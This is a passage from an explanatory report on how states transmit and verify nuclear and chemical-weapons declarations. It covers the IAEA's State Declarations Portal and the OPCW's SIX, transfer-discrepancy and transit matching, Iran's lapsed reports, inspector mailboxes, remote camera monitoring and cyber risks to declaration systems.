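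The portal still carried only a small share of the IAEA's communications. In Murray and colleagues' chart, no year exceeds 1,200 submissions, and even 1,200 would be only about 5 percent of the 23,682 communications the IAEA registered in 2020. The two figures are not quite comparable, because one submission can contain several files and the IAEA may have counted each as a communication. But the gap is too wide for this to explain fully, and many states that had joined the portal were probably still using other channels too.

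Later figures are vaguer. The IAEA says it operates the portal in collaboration with over 90 member states and international organisations. On the page for its training course, IAEA's *State Declarations Portal*, which was online in August 2025, it says it developed the portal in close collaboration with over 100. Neither figure is the number of states that file through the portal, and the IAEA seems not to have published that number for 2025 or 2026.

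The IAEA still handles some declared information on paper. In 2025 it reported that it had introduced software to help process these hard copies, so that its staff would have less to type in by hand.

Some authorities may not have registered yet, and a state with little nuclear material may file so rarely that a letter is easier. The training course takes four to eight hours and is available only in English. That time is easier to justify for an authority that reports every month than for an official who sends a single page each year.

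The IAEA still sees room to improve the portal. In January 2026 it listed the 17 capabilities that most needed outside support, including states' ability to submit and review their reports efficiently and correspond with the Department of Safeguards. The IAEA's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but improvements to its systems depend heavily on voluntary contributions, so the portal's development depends partly on whether member states choose to fund it.

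### The United States tests the portal and adopts it

The United States took five years to decide. Its Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) prepares the country's accounting reports for the IAEA. *Interfaces between Nuclear Security and State Systems of Accounting and control* (Begley, Magleby and colleagues, 2024) describes NMMSS as the accountancy arm of the US system, which tracks where nuclear material is and how it moves.

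According to *Testing and Evaluation of the IAEA Safeguards State Declaration Portal (SDP)* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2019), NMMSS sends the IAEA more than 60,000 lines of data a year. These cover imports and exports of certain nuclear materials, and the inventories and material balances of selected plants. A new channel that caused errors in 1 percent of lines would give staff more than 600 extra errors a year to investigate.

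The NMMSS team therefore tested the portal before using it. They looked at whether its encryption methods suited their data, what quality checks it offered, how easy it was to use and how it managed reports. In 2019 they still had issues to consider and steps to complete before they could adopt it. The decision to adopt it came in June 2022.

A year later, Dessaules, Begley and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding the IAEA Communications Process*, reported several benefits. Reports and the IAEA's feedback now travelled in near real time, and users received a notice as soon as a message from the IAEA arrived. The portal also gave them a library of earlier submissions and a workspace that they could adapt for the US agencies involved. The workspace formalized how the agencies coordinated, reviewed and approved each report.

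They thought the most important benefit was a large drop in false errors in transit matching, the IAEA's comparison of one state's reported shipments with another's reported receipts. NMMSS staff had spent time investigating each false error, only to find that the shipment was correctly reported. The abstract doesn't give the number of these errors before and after the change, so it is hard to judge how large the drop was or how much of it came from the portal.

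Faster feedback may explain part of it. Staff who learn of a problem while they still have the shipping papers at hand can settle it before it turns into a longer inquiry. Dessaules and colleagues also mention alerts that warn users of a possible error or omission in a data field. The portal receives the files already encrypted, so it cannot inspect the figures inside them. The alerts must therefore concern fields that users fill in on the website, or come from a check that runs before encryption.

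Their account is useful because NMMSS is a demanding user and examined the portal critically before adopting it, but several of its authors work for the US agencies that chose the portal, and another works for a contractor. Murray and colleagues work for the IAEA, which built the portal. They call the SDP the most secure channel between states and the Department of Safeguards, which is plausible because the alternatives include fax and ordinary post.

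No independent audit of the portal seems to be public, so outsiders have little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attack. Murray and colleagues omit details of the defences of the IAEA's operating systems and internal networks because they are sensitive. This is sensible, but a state deciding whether to trust the portal with its declarations has to rely largely on the IAEA's word or its own tests.

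### The portal and SIX

In both the IAEA's portal and the OPCW's SIX, the user signs and encrypts a file before uploading it, and some accompanying text stays readable. By mid-2021, the IAEA's portal had more than twice as many submissions as SIX had documents, although the portal had opened nearly three years later. This is largely because nuclear accounting may require a state to report changes every month, while most chemical declarations are annual.

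| | State Declarations Portal (IAEA) | SIX (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | May 2017 | July 2014 |
| Use by states | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Login | PIN and a code from a hardware token, as of 2021 | Password, PIN and a software token |
| Readable text beside the file | State, user, date and description | Accompanying message |
| Role for companies | Plant operators can work in separate compartments | None; companies can send data to their authority through EDIS |
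| States and users, mid-2021 | 94 states, 284 users | 61 states, 107 users |
| Received from states by mid-2021 | 3,551 submissions | 1,539 documents |
| Latest count of users | None public since 2021, it seems | 69 states, 137 users in April 2026 |
| Security audit | None public, it seems | The OPCW reported audits before the launch |

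## What happens after receipt: error checks, matching and missing reports

After decrypting a file, staff in The Hague or Vienna can check its contents. Some checks need only the file itself. Others compare it with the state's earlier reports or with reports from other states. Comparisons between states can reveal mistakes that the national authority could not find, because it never sees the other country's figures. The table gives examples of each stage for the thiodiglycol declaration and Neptune's accounting reports.

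| Stage | Chemical declaration | Nuclear accounting report |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The last digit of a CAS number does not fit the others | An extra space has shifted the weight by one column |
| Internal consistency | Exports by country do not add up to the national total | Two entries in one report have the same number |
| Earlier reports | Plant EX-017 declares ten times last year's production | The opening inventory differs from the last physical count |
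| Other states' reports | The Netherlands declares 3 tonnes of imports instead of 5 | Neptune reports exporting FUEL0114 twice, but the customer reports one receipt |
| Request for clarification | The Secretariat writes to both states | The IAEA lists the shipment as unmatched |
| Correction | The state sends back a reply form or an amendment | The state sends a new entry that refers to the old one |
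| Inspection planning | The Secretariat uses the data to select plants | The IAEA uses the result in its evaluation of the state |

### The OPCW's Verification Information System

The OPCW's Verification Information System (VIS) is made up of its programs for handling declarations. These include EDNA, EDIS and SIX, and the Secretariat has further programs for storing and analysing data. A file from EDNA has already been through similar checks, so it should arrive with few formatting faults. Staff must first convert a paper declaration into data, and they can introduce typing errors when they do.

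VIS-Industry is the part of the system that stores industry declarations. The OPCW began a project to modernise it in 2020, expecting the old program to become "increasingly unstable". The project team designed a new architecture and listed the work to be done, but unexpected staff changes kept the team from starting on the software in 2021, and the OPCW paused the project. As of September 2022, the OPCW planned to hire replacements by the end of that year and then resume.

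The Secretariat was replacing its older analysis software with Qlik Sense, a commercial program for building reports and charts from declaration data. In 2022 it also began using an add-on to help produce inspection mandates, which set out what an inspection team is to do at a plant. The add-on saves time, but an error in a declaration can pass more directly into the inspectors' instructions.

### When two countries declare different amounts

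States declare their trade by partner country, so the Secretariat receives two figures for the same trade. It counts a transfer discrepancy if the figures differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold (1 tonne for thiodiglycol, 30 tonnes for any Schedule 3 chemical), or if one state declares an amount above the threshold and the other declares nothing.

Discrepancies are very common. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a summary by the Stimson Center, a US think tank, gives the OPCW's figures for 2019. States declared 1,603 transfers, of which 817 were above the thresholds. Discrepancies appeared in 581 of those 817 (71 percent) and involved 92 states. Rates in the preceding years were similar. A "transfer" here presumably means a year's trade in one chemical between two states, because the rule compares annual totals.

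With so many discrepancies, a mismatch alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Most of the causes listed in the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) are clerical or come from differences in national law.

| Cause | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting error | "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others | The Secretariat amends the declaration from the reply form |
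| Wrong chemical | An exporter declares one scheduled chemical as another | The reply form corrects one chemical, and the state may have to amend the other separately |
| Wrong quantity | A company gives the weight of a whole mixture instead of the chemical in it | The Secretariat amends the declaration from the reply form |
| Missing declaration | The importing state has not filed | The state must file |
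| Year-end shipment | A cargo leaves in December and arrives in January | The Secretariat subtracts the cargo from the discrepancies of both years |
| Different concentration limits | One state counts mixtures above 10 percent, the other only those above 30 percent | No amendment |
| Wrong partner | An exporter names a country that the cargo only passed through | The state may have to amend its declaration |
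| Nothing found | The state checks its records and finds no error | The state confirms its figure |

Two accurate declarations can differ when a shipment leaves in one year and arrives in the next. Suppose the thiodiglycol plant ships 3 tonnes to the Netherlands in June 2025 and 2 tonnes on 29 December, and the second cargo arrives on 3 January 2026. In 2026 the plant ships another 5 tonnes, all of which arrive that year.

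| Year | Exporter declares | Netherlands declares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| 2026 | 5 tonnes | 7 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Both years | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | None |

Each year's difference is above 1 tonne, so one late cargo produces two discrepancies. The Secretariat can detect the first in spring 2026, once both states have filed for 2025, or later if either state files late. The exporting state then fills in the reply form, selects "End of the Year Shipment" and enters 2 tonnes. The Secretariat can easily check this explanation a year later, because the missing 2 tonnes should appear in the Dutch declaration for 2026.

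Differences in concentration limits do not cancel out like this. OPCW rules let a state leave mixtures containing 30 percent or less of chemicals such as thiodiglycol out of its declarations, but a state may set a stricter limit. In the OPCW's example, a state with a 10 percent limit declares 25.8 tonnes of exports, while its partner, which applies the 30 percent limit, declares 21 tonnes of imports. Both have followed the rules, and if the trade continues, their figures will differ by about 4.8 tonnes every year.

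A state is supposed to add up all its companies' exports and then compare the total with the weight threshold. Some states apply the threshold to each company instead, so a trader that exports less than 1 tonne never reports. In one of the OPCW's examples, this leads the exporting state to declare 1.2 tonnes while its partner declares 2.6. The guidance lists this among the causes of mismatches that require no amendment, even though the exporter's total is incomplete.

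The Secretariat also stops pursuing a discrepancy once it falls below the threshold. In another example, one state declares exporting 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and its partner declares importing 20. The exporter then discovers that 20 of the 55 tonnes were triethanolamine, the next chemical on the list. The correction cuts the difference from 35 tonnes to 15, which no longer counts as a discrepancy, so neither state has to explain it.

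In 2025, the OPCW sent discrepancy letters to 44 states through SIX. About twice as many states had discrepancies in 2019, so it's likely that many others still received their letters some other way. States can return the form by email, but they must refer to each discrepancy by its code and leave out the other state's name. They must send confidential explanations through SIX or deliver them by hand.

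### How the IAEA matches shipments with receipts

For transit matching, the IAEA compares individual shipments, while the OPCW compares annual totals. When Neptune reports exporting batch FUEL0114, the IAEA's software looks for a receipt of that batch in another country's reports. It does the same for movements between two plants in one country.

*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow et al., 2016) gives the most detailed public account. Gilligan, Snow and their colleagues brought together officials from the United States, Japan, Canada, Euratom and the IAEA at Oak Ridge to work out why so many shipments failed to match. The IAEA was then receiving reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers. Its software automatically matched about 95 percent of domestic transfers but only 25 percent of foreign ones.

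Staff have to deal with the rest. The paper does not break down the 500,000 transfers into domestic and foreign, but even if all of them had been domestic, staff would have had to handle 5 percent, or 25,000 a year. If a tenth had been foreign, the number would have been 60,000. The rates may have improved since 2016.

Domestic transfers are easier to match because one authority receives both reports and can check that they agree before sending them to Vienna. For an export, the two reports come from different governments. Matching works best if the receiving plant copies the shipper's weight and batch name. If Neptune's customer renames FUEL0114 "A-77", the software may fail to match the receipt with the shipment, even though the assembly arrived intact.

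Much of the five nuclear-weapon states' reporting on exports and imports is voluntary. One of them may report a shipment that the receiving state decides not to report, or may leave out fields that the software needs. Either way, the IAEA has to examine the transfer by hand.

Gilligan and colleagues also gave the participants some hypothetical cases to solve. In one, Neptune correctly reported an export, but the ship carrying it then broke down and returned to port. In another, the IAEA found that the plant named as the recipient had been decommissioned, so the report probably contained a wrong code. In both cases, material would appear to have left one country and never reached another.

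The IAEA tells states about unmatched transfers in quarterly "Import Communications" and twice-yearly statements. Some cases stay open for years or even decades, and they become harder to resolve as staff leave and plants close. The officials at the meeting suggested that each authority have one email address for these questions, which would stay the same when staff changed. They also recommended that authorities contact their counterparts in important trading partners directly, so that the two sides could confirm a receipt without waiting for the IAEA to find a problem.

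They also asked the IAEA for a clearer definition of a good report and more detail about what had gone wrong with each unmatched transfer. A state that learns only that a shipment has no match must check the date, weight, batch name and recipient in turn. If it knows that the batch name differs, it can usually go straight to the right line.

**Better data entry in the United States.** If a US clerk leaves out the batch name of an export, the software may open two cases, a shipment without a receipt and a receipt without a shipment, even though the material arrived and the receiving country reported everything correctly. The portal's alerts let staff fix such entries before the comparison, which is probably one reason for the drop in false mismatches that Dessaules and colleagues reported. The alerts leave IAEA staff with fewer innocent cases to check, but they don't help them find a shipment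 that nobody entered.

Authorities can do much of this checking themselves. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that authorities match domestic transfers and run quality checks before they file, and that all their plants use the same codes to describe material. Some authorities would need new legal powers to require this.

### Iran's missing reports

The IAEA can easily notice a missing report because it knows what each state must send and when, but getting the state to send it can be much harder. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran sent no accounting reports for any of its safeguarded facilities from the Israeli and US attacks of June 2025 until 3 September. Under the usual rule, Iran had to report June's inventory changes by 30 July and July's by 30 August, so two monthly deadlines had passed. Iran was also required to send a special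 report, without delay, on the facilities that had been hit and the nuclear material in them.

The channel between Iran and the IAEA still worked. They went on exchanging letters, and in September 2025 they signed an agreement in Cairo under which Iran would report on the damaged facilities "at the earliest possible time". By 12 November Iran had still not submitted the special report, although the IAEA noted that it had "begun to facilitate" reporting and access for undamaged facilities. Eight days later Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

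Access to the undamaged facilities improved for a while. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited all 13 at least once by late February, except a power station in early construction that contained no nuclear material. Iran had provided no declarations, reports or access for the damaged facilities.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) recorded that, since the previous report, Iran had given the agency no information on the status of any declared facility except the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Inspectors had returned only to Bushehr. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog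 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

The gap was still open in November 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes an IAEA report of 13 November in which the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. It also did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was. These figures date from June 2025 and rest partly on estimates. The IAEA aims to be able to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb within a month. After 17 months without verification, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but this is not a finding that Iran had done so.

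Iran argues that the attacks and the threat of more make normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it. Iran's security concern is understandable, because a truthful report would show the IAEA where the uranium is, and Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. Encryption could keep the report secret on its way to Vienna but would not resolve Iran's distrust of the people who would read it there.

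Other countries' reports can't fill much of the gap. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), so a second government should have records of that fuel. But Iran enriched the 440.9 kg itself, so no other state has a record of a shipment or receipt to compare with it. Satellite images showed vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but the IAEA can't tell from them what the vehicles carried.

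### When both sides leave out the same shipment

Comparing two states' reports works well if at least one of them is right. It can reveal a shipment that one side forgot, entered twice or assigned to the wrong country. For chemicals, the difference also has to exceed the threshold, so a state could leave out 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 export that its partner declares without the Secretariat counting a discrepancy.

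Matching cannot reveal a shipment that both states leave out. Suppose the thiodiglycol plant secretly sells 3 tonnes abroad, the buyer does not declare the purchase, and the plant leaves the 3 tonnes out of its declared production. The plant's figures still add up and agree with the other country's, so the declaration passes every check in the table at the start of this section.

Two governments can also legally omit the same trade. A 10-tonne cargo of 25 percent thiodiglycol solution contains 2.5 tonnes of the chemical, which is above the annual threshold of 1 tonne. If both countries use the 30 percent concentration limit, neither has to declare the cargo.

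Even two complete reports may not be independent. If a seller puts the wrong chemical on the shipping papers and both companies report from them, the two governments will declare the same wrong chemical. In nuclear accounting, the receiver starts by copying the shipper's weight, so a match shows that the two reports refer to the same shipment, but not that the weight is correct. The receiver provides independent evidence only by measuring the material and reporting a difference.

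Physical counts provide a further check in nuclear accounting. If two plants both leave a 150 kg shipment out of their reports, the sender's next count should be 150 kg below its books and the receiver's 150 kg above. This works only for material that was already recorded. If a plant produces uranium that it never records and sends it to a secret site, neither the count nor the matching of reports will show anything missing, and inspectors have to find the material or traces of it themselves.

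## Frequent reporting in nuclear safeguards: operator mailboxes and remote instrument data

Plants usually count their nuclear material only about once a year, and the monthly accounting reports can describe events from two months earlier. In that time, a fuel factory can receive uranium, turn it into fuel and ship it, so inspectors may never see it. The State Declarations Portal delivers reports faster but doesn't change their deadlines. According to the IAEA, 127 states had joined the portal by the end of June 2025, up from 94 in mid-2021.

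At some plants the IAEA gets information much sooner. The operator may file figures daily in a mailbox that inspectors open when they arrive unannounced, or instruments may send their readings to the IAEA automatically.

### The operator commits first

Suppose Neptune's fuel factory has a mailbox. At the end of each working day, the operator enters the day's receipts, finished fuel assemblies and shipments, with batch names, weights and storage positions. The mailbox can be a computer at the plant under IAEA seal, or the operator can send the entries to the agency in an encrypted message. Either way, each entry gets a time stamp, and the operator can't change it later without being noticed.

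On Thursday morning, inspectors call to say they will arrive in two hours. They open the mailbox, pick some assemblies from Wednesday's entry, find them in the storeroom and measure them. If the operator could write Wednesday's entry after the call, he could make it match whatever was in the storeroom. But he had to file it on Wednesday evening, so the inspectors are checking a statement he made without knowing whether anyone would check it.

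The fuel also has to be there when inspectors come, so operators agree to keep new receipts and finished products on site for a set period, which takes up storage space and can delay deliveries. The IAEA has used mailboxes mainly at factories that make low-enriched fuel and at centrifuge enrichment plants, where material arrives and leaves in separate containers that are fairly easy to hold back and count.

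Surprise inspections are hard to arrange. If an inspector has to apply for a visa or book an escort for each visit, the plant's operator may find out days ahead. If inspectors always come on a Tuesday, an operator can cheat on other days with less risk of being caught.

The mailbox holds the operator's figures, and the state still has to send its formal accounting report later. Inspectors can then compare the two with each other and with the plant's ledger. In the year to June 2024 the IAEA introduced software that imports operators' ledgers and compares them with the state's reports, even when a plant changes its data format. If Neptune's factory declares 40 assemblies in the mailbox and the state reports 38, someone has to explain the difference.

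### The chance of catching a false entry

Say that the operator files a false entry on one day in ten, and inspectors visit on five days chosen at random. They check only the entry for the chosen day and always notice if it is false. Each visit has a 90 percent chance of landing on an honest day. If the visits are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times:

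chance of catching at least one false entry = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, or about 41 percent

Real visits are not quite independent, because inspectors would not pick the same day twice. For a plant that works 250 days a year and files 25 false entries, the exact figure is 41.2 percent instead of 41.0, so assuming independence makes little difference.

The assumption that inspectors always notice a false entry matters much more. Suppose an entry covers 20 assemblies and misdescribes one of them. If the inspectors have time to measure five, they have a one in four chance of picking the misdescribed one, even when they arrive on the right day.

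| Visits | Inspectors check all 20 items | Inspectors check 5 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 22% |
| 22 | 90% | 43% |

Keeping the fuel on site for longer improves these odds. If every assembly stays for ten working days, inspectors can test ten days of entries in one visit. An operator who cheats on exactly every tenth day would always have one false entry among them. Measuring a quarter of the items from each of those days would catch him within five visits about 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), but the inspectors would have to measure 50 items per visit instead of five.

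A 41 percent chance would probably deter an operator who has little to gain, but perhaps not a government that badly wants the material. A false entry that inspectors find may be a typing error, so they would need to look for a pattern, or for the missing assembly, before treating it as anything worse.

Inspectors can also use the mailbox to detect material that the operator omits entirely, provided it is still in the building when they walk through. To detect material removed between visits, they need a camera or a seal on the door.

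### What the instruments watch

The IAEA uses what it calls remote data transmission to collect readings automatically from its unattended equipment, which includes cameras, electronic seals and radiation sensors. The data go to its headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office. Inspectors don't have to travel to collect them, and the IAEA can see early when a device is starting to fail.

In 2021 the IAEA monitored 148 facilities remotely and maintained 1,378 surveillance cameras, including cameras without a remote link. It reported 159 facilities and 1,414 cameras for 2022, and 165 facilities and 1,376 cameras for 2023. Over the two years the number of facilities grew by 11 percent while the number of cameras was almost unchanged, which suggests that much of the work went into connecting existing equipment.

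The current figure is probably higher than the 2023 one. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the IAEA approved procedures for the routine use of remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. In the previous twelve months it had worked on similar procedures for light-water reactors and a storage facility in Switzerland, and for one storage facility each in Mexico and Slovenia. In January 2026 the IAEA sought outside support for priorities that included expanding remote monitoring. It does not seem to publish the number of separate data streams, and one facility may have a single camera or dozens of instruments.

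Light-water reactors suit this kind of monitoring well. Operators load fuel only when the reactor is shut down and open, typically every year or two. Between refuellings the lid stays on and heavy containers should rarely move, so long stretches of pictures should show no activity.

### From the sensor to the inspector's screen

A surveillance camera takes pictures at a set interval, which must be shorter than the time anyone would need to move a container of spent fuel out of view. The IAEA's current digital cameras sign each picture inside a tamper-indicating housing, and the private key stays in the camera. Signing inside the camera matters because the plant's staff, whom the camera is meant to watch, may have access to every cable and computer the pictures pass through afterwards.

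Electronic seals follow the same principle. A typical one sends light through a loop of optical fibre around a lid or door and records when the loop opens. The newest model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had started to replace an older type and was in eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography.

Older analogue cameras are harder to protect. They send an ordinary video signal down a cable to a recording unit, so somebody could splice in a false picture before the unit signs it. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* describes a way of watching the cable itself. The unit sends a test signal along the cable and listens for echoes, since a cut or splice reflects part of the signal. In a cable that carries signals at 200,000 km per second, an echo after 100 nanoseconds comes from 10 metres away:

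distance = speed × time ÷ 2 = 200,000,000 m/s × 0.0000001 s ÷ 2 = 10 m

Specialists finished assessing this method's weaknesses in 2020, and the IAEA planned to add routine review of the echo data to its software by mid-2023.

The device keeps its own copy of the data in local storage, often on a memory card. Neutrons at a nuclear plant can corrupt these cards, so the IAEA planned to fit about 250 cameras with small neutron shields from early 2022.

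The data travel to Vienna through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel across ordinary communication lines. In recent years the IAEA has changed its system to poll the cameras, sensors and collection computers directly where possible. Polling means that the IAEA's computer requests the data instead of waiting for them, so it quickly detects when a device does not respond.

Someone still has to review the surveillance images. If 1,376 cameras each took one every five minutes, they would produce nearly 400,000 a day. The IAEA uses machine learning for routine parts of this work. By mid-2025 it had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. Other software combines data from different instruments so that an inspector can see whether a radiation peak and a passing container belong to the same event. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA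 authorised this software for more than 20 additional facilities.

An automated extension, the Near Real Time System, is meant to shorten the wait between recording and analysis. The IAEA and the European Commission were developing it for Finland's underground repository for spent fuel, where inspectors will have no practical way to remeasure fuel after burial. They had a first prototype by mid-2025, so even in nuclear safeguards fast analysis is newer and rarer than fast transmission.

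### When the link fails

If the connection breaks, the instruments keep recording, and the IAEA collects the stored data once the connection returns. Engineers call this store-and-forward operation. The IAEA then checks the signatures and looks for gaps in the timestamps. Whether any evidence is lost depends on which part failed.

| Fault | At the plant | In Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| The internet connection goes down | Recording continues | The data arrive late |
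| The mains power fails | Recording continues while the backup power lasts | The data arrive late, with a gap if the backup runs out |
| The camera fails | Recording stops, unless a second device covers the area | A gap |
| The memory card fails before the IAEA has collected the data | The data are lost, unless another copy exists | A gap |

Storage is rarely the limit for still pictures. At 100 kilobytes each, one picture every five minutes comes to about 29 megabytes a day, and a 32-gigabyte card would hold three years of pictures.

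Inspectors cancelled or delayed many trips during the pandemic, but according to the IAEA every remotely monitored facility kept transmitting data, and staff could recover the data from the others once they were able to travel. In Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors away from some facilities, the IAEA says remote transmission and unattended instruments have been vital for keeping track of nuclear material.

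Until the backlog arrives, though, the IAEA cannot tell whether a cable failed or somebody cut it. A complete record resolves the doubt even if it arrives late, but if data are missing, inspectors may have to measure the material again. A gap threatens what Georgia Tech describes as a chain of verification over time. That chain broke when North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, and outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

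The IAEA says that its surveillance systems, measuring instruments and electronic seals exceeded 99.9 percent availability in the year to June 2025. It defines availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses, so this means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. The formula counts failures but not how long they lasted, so the figure is different from uptime, where 99.9 percent would mean less than nine hours of downtime a year. It is also a poor measure of the internet connection's reliability, since a camera that keeps recording while its link is down has not failed.

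### Who owns the equipment

The IAEA owns and maintains most of the monitoring equipment it relies on. In mid-2025 its safeguards department had about 55,600 registered items in use at headquarters and in 59 states. They had cost more than €259 million. The register also covers laboratory and office equipment, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much monitoring equipment there is. The department expects that from the late 2020s replacements will cost more than the contributions it usually receives.

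The IAEA can also read the devices' serial numbers over the link, so inspectors no longer have to find every device in person to confirm that it is still there.

The IAEA shares some instruments with a state or regional authority, an arrangement called joint use. The authority may supply the cameras, help install and maintain them, or write software to review the data. Sharing means that a plant does not need two cameras watching the same pond. But because the IAEA's job is to check the state, it needs its own assurance that the state's equipment has not altered the data. Signing the data at the sensor provides some of that assurance if the IAEA can be sure who controls the keys.

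The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty, relies even more on equipment that others operate. States run most of its monitoring stations, which listen for nuclear explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air. The main seismic stations and the underwater and infrasound stations continuously send signed data to Vienna, and the signature lets the CTBTO detect changes made on the way, including by the host country. The CTBTO passes the data on to its member states, which can do their own analysis. Seismometers mostly record earthquakes, but a camera inside a fuel factory records commercial and security secrets, so the IAEA could not easily share its data as openly.

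### Why a sensor cannot make a declaration

A camera at Neptune's power station might show a heavy container leaving the spent fuel pond at 10:40 on 3 March. The state's accounting report might list a shipment of 12 spent fuel assemblies that day, with the weight of their uranium and plutonium. The footage would not show how many assemblies are inside the container, how much plutonium they contain or who will receive them. The report gives all of this, but relies on the state's word.

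The camera record and the operator's report can also be wrong in different ways. Someone may have pointed the camera at a photograph of an empty pond, while the report may be based on a wrong number from the plant. The signatures would be valid in both cases. Falsifying both records is harder than falsifying one, because the false images and the false report have to agree.

Unlike instrument data, a declaration commits the state to what it reports. If it reports 12 assemblies and inspectors find 11, the government has to correct its report or explain the difference. If a radiation monitor gives a reading that suggests 11, a fault in the monitor is the first explanation to consider. A declaration also covers places where the IAEA has no instruments.

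The camera's picture may reach Vienna the same day, but the state has until 30 April to send its report on the March shipment. For up to eight weeks, an analyst who sees the container leave may have no declaration to compare it with. A mailbox could shorten that wait, though faster cameras would not. If the operator entered the shipment on the evening of 3 March, the analyst could compare the entry with the picture while the container was still on the road.

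## Cyber and integrity risks to declaration systems

SIX encrypts the thiodiglycol plant's 40-tonne figure only between the national authority and the Secretariat. Before and after transmission, people have to be able to read the figure, so an intruder in the right place could read it too. The same is true of nuclear accounting reports sent to Vienna. The table traces a declaration from the plant to the archive.

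| Place | What an intruder could read or alter | What could delay or block the report | Main safeguard | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's records | One company's output and customers | The company cannot file with its authority | Logins, sum checks, inspections | A false figure that fits the others |
| The national authority's computer | Every company's figures, and the state's private key | A broken or locked computer | The state's own security and backups | False reports with a valid signature |
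| Key exchange | Files that a user encrypts with an impostor's key | An expired or wrong key | Fingerprints | Keys and fingerprints that arrive in the same email |
| The public portal | Metadata and accompanying messages | An outage close to a deadline | End-to-end encryption, a second login factor | Who sends what, and when |
| The secretariat's internal network | Readable declarations from every state | A shutdown that cuts staff off from the data | A separate network, limits on administrators | Insiders and stolen administrator accounts |
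| Archives and redistribution | Old declarations, and copies in other capitals | Lost keys or backups | Classification, redaction | The security of each recipient |

### Before the file is encrypted

An intruder who lowered the plant's production figure from 40 tonnes to 30 would also have to take 10 tonnes off the amounts recorded for ink, domestic sales or exports, or a sum check would reject the form. Inspectors could still find the change by comparing the declaration with the plant's own ledger. Sending the company a copy of the final entry would cost the authority very little, and the company could then find the change much sooner.

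The national authority is a more valuable target because it holds every company's figures. The British authority, for example, keeps company declarations in an online database, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. Someone who broke into such a database could read a whole country's declarations without accessing SIX. An intruder who also had the official's private key and login could file a false declaration in the state's name.

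Someone who controlled the official's computer might not need her signing key. He could change the file after she reviewed it and before she signed it, and the false figure would then carry her genuine signature. She can reduce this risk by opening and signing the final file on a second computer that never goes online.

A state can protect itself against delays by filing early. The United Kingdom submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, so a week-long breakdown at either end would not necessarily have made it late. The OPCW's information infrastructure was available 99 percent of the time in 2024, according to its *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025). If the OPCW measures availability around the clock, that figure means more than three and a half days of downtime a year. Such downtime hardly matters for an annual declaration unless it falls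 in the last week of March. The figure covers all of the OPCW's infrastructure, so SIX's own availability may have been higher or lower.

### Inside the secretariats

An intruder in a secretariat's internal network could do the most damage, since staff there work with readable declarations from every state. The IAEA decrypts files only inside its separate safeguards network. In 2024, the OPCW replaced its Security Critical Network with a new environment for its most sensitive information, according to *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

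The OPCW also introduced a tool to control administrators' accounts, which is meant to make their passwords harder to misuse if stolen. An analyst's account may open only the files she needs, but an administrator can often change those limits, so an administrator's password is far more useful to an intruder. This description comes from the Director-General's own statement on internal control, and outsiders can't check how well the new arrangements work.

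Improving security can disrupt other work. In 2024 the OPCW had to shut down a system during the move to a new platform called CITADEL. This caused a trivial delay in registering incoming documents, with 98.8 percent registered within two days against a target of 99 percent. The project also took staff away from modernising VIS-Industry, the program that stores industry declarations. That work was 40 percent complete at the end of 2024 instead of the planned 60 percent, so the OPCW has to keep older software running for longer.

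Redistribution creates more places to protect. In 2025 the Secretariat sent redacted declarations through SIX to 35 states. Suppose each of those governments had a 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99³⁵ = 0.30, or 30 percent

The 1 percent figure is only an assumption, but the example shows how quickly small risks add up. Redaction limits the harm, because an intruder in one of those capitals would not find everything the Secretariat holds. The treaty gives members this access so they can check on one another, and the OPCW could not remove the risk without weakening that ability.

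### The Russian operation in The Hague

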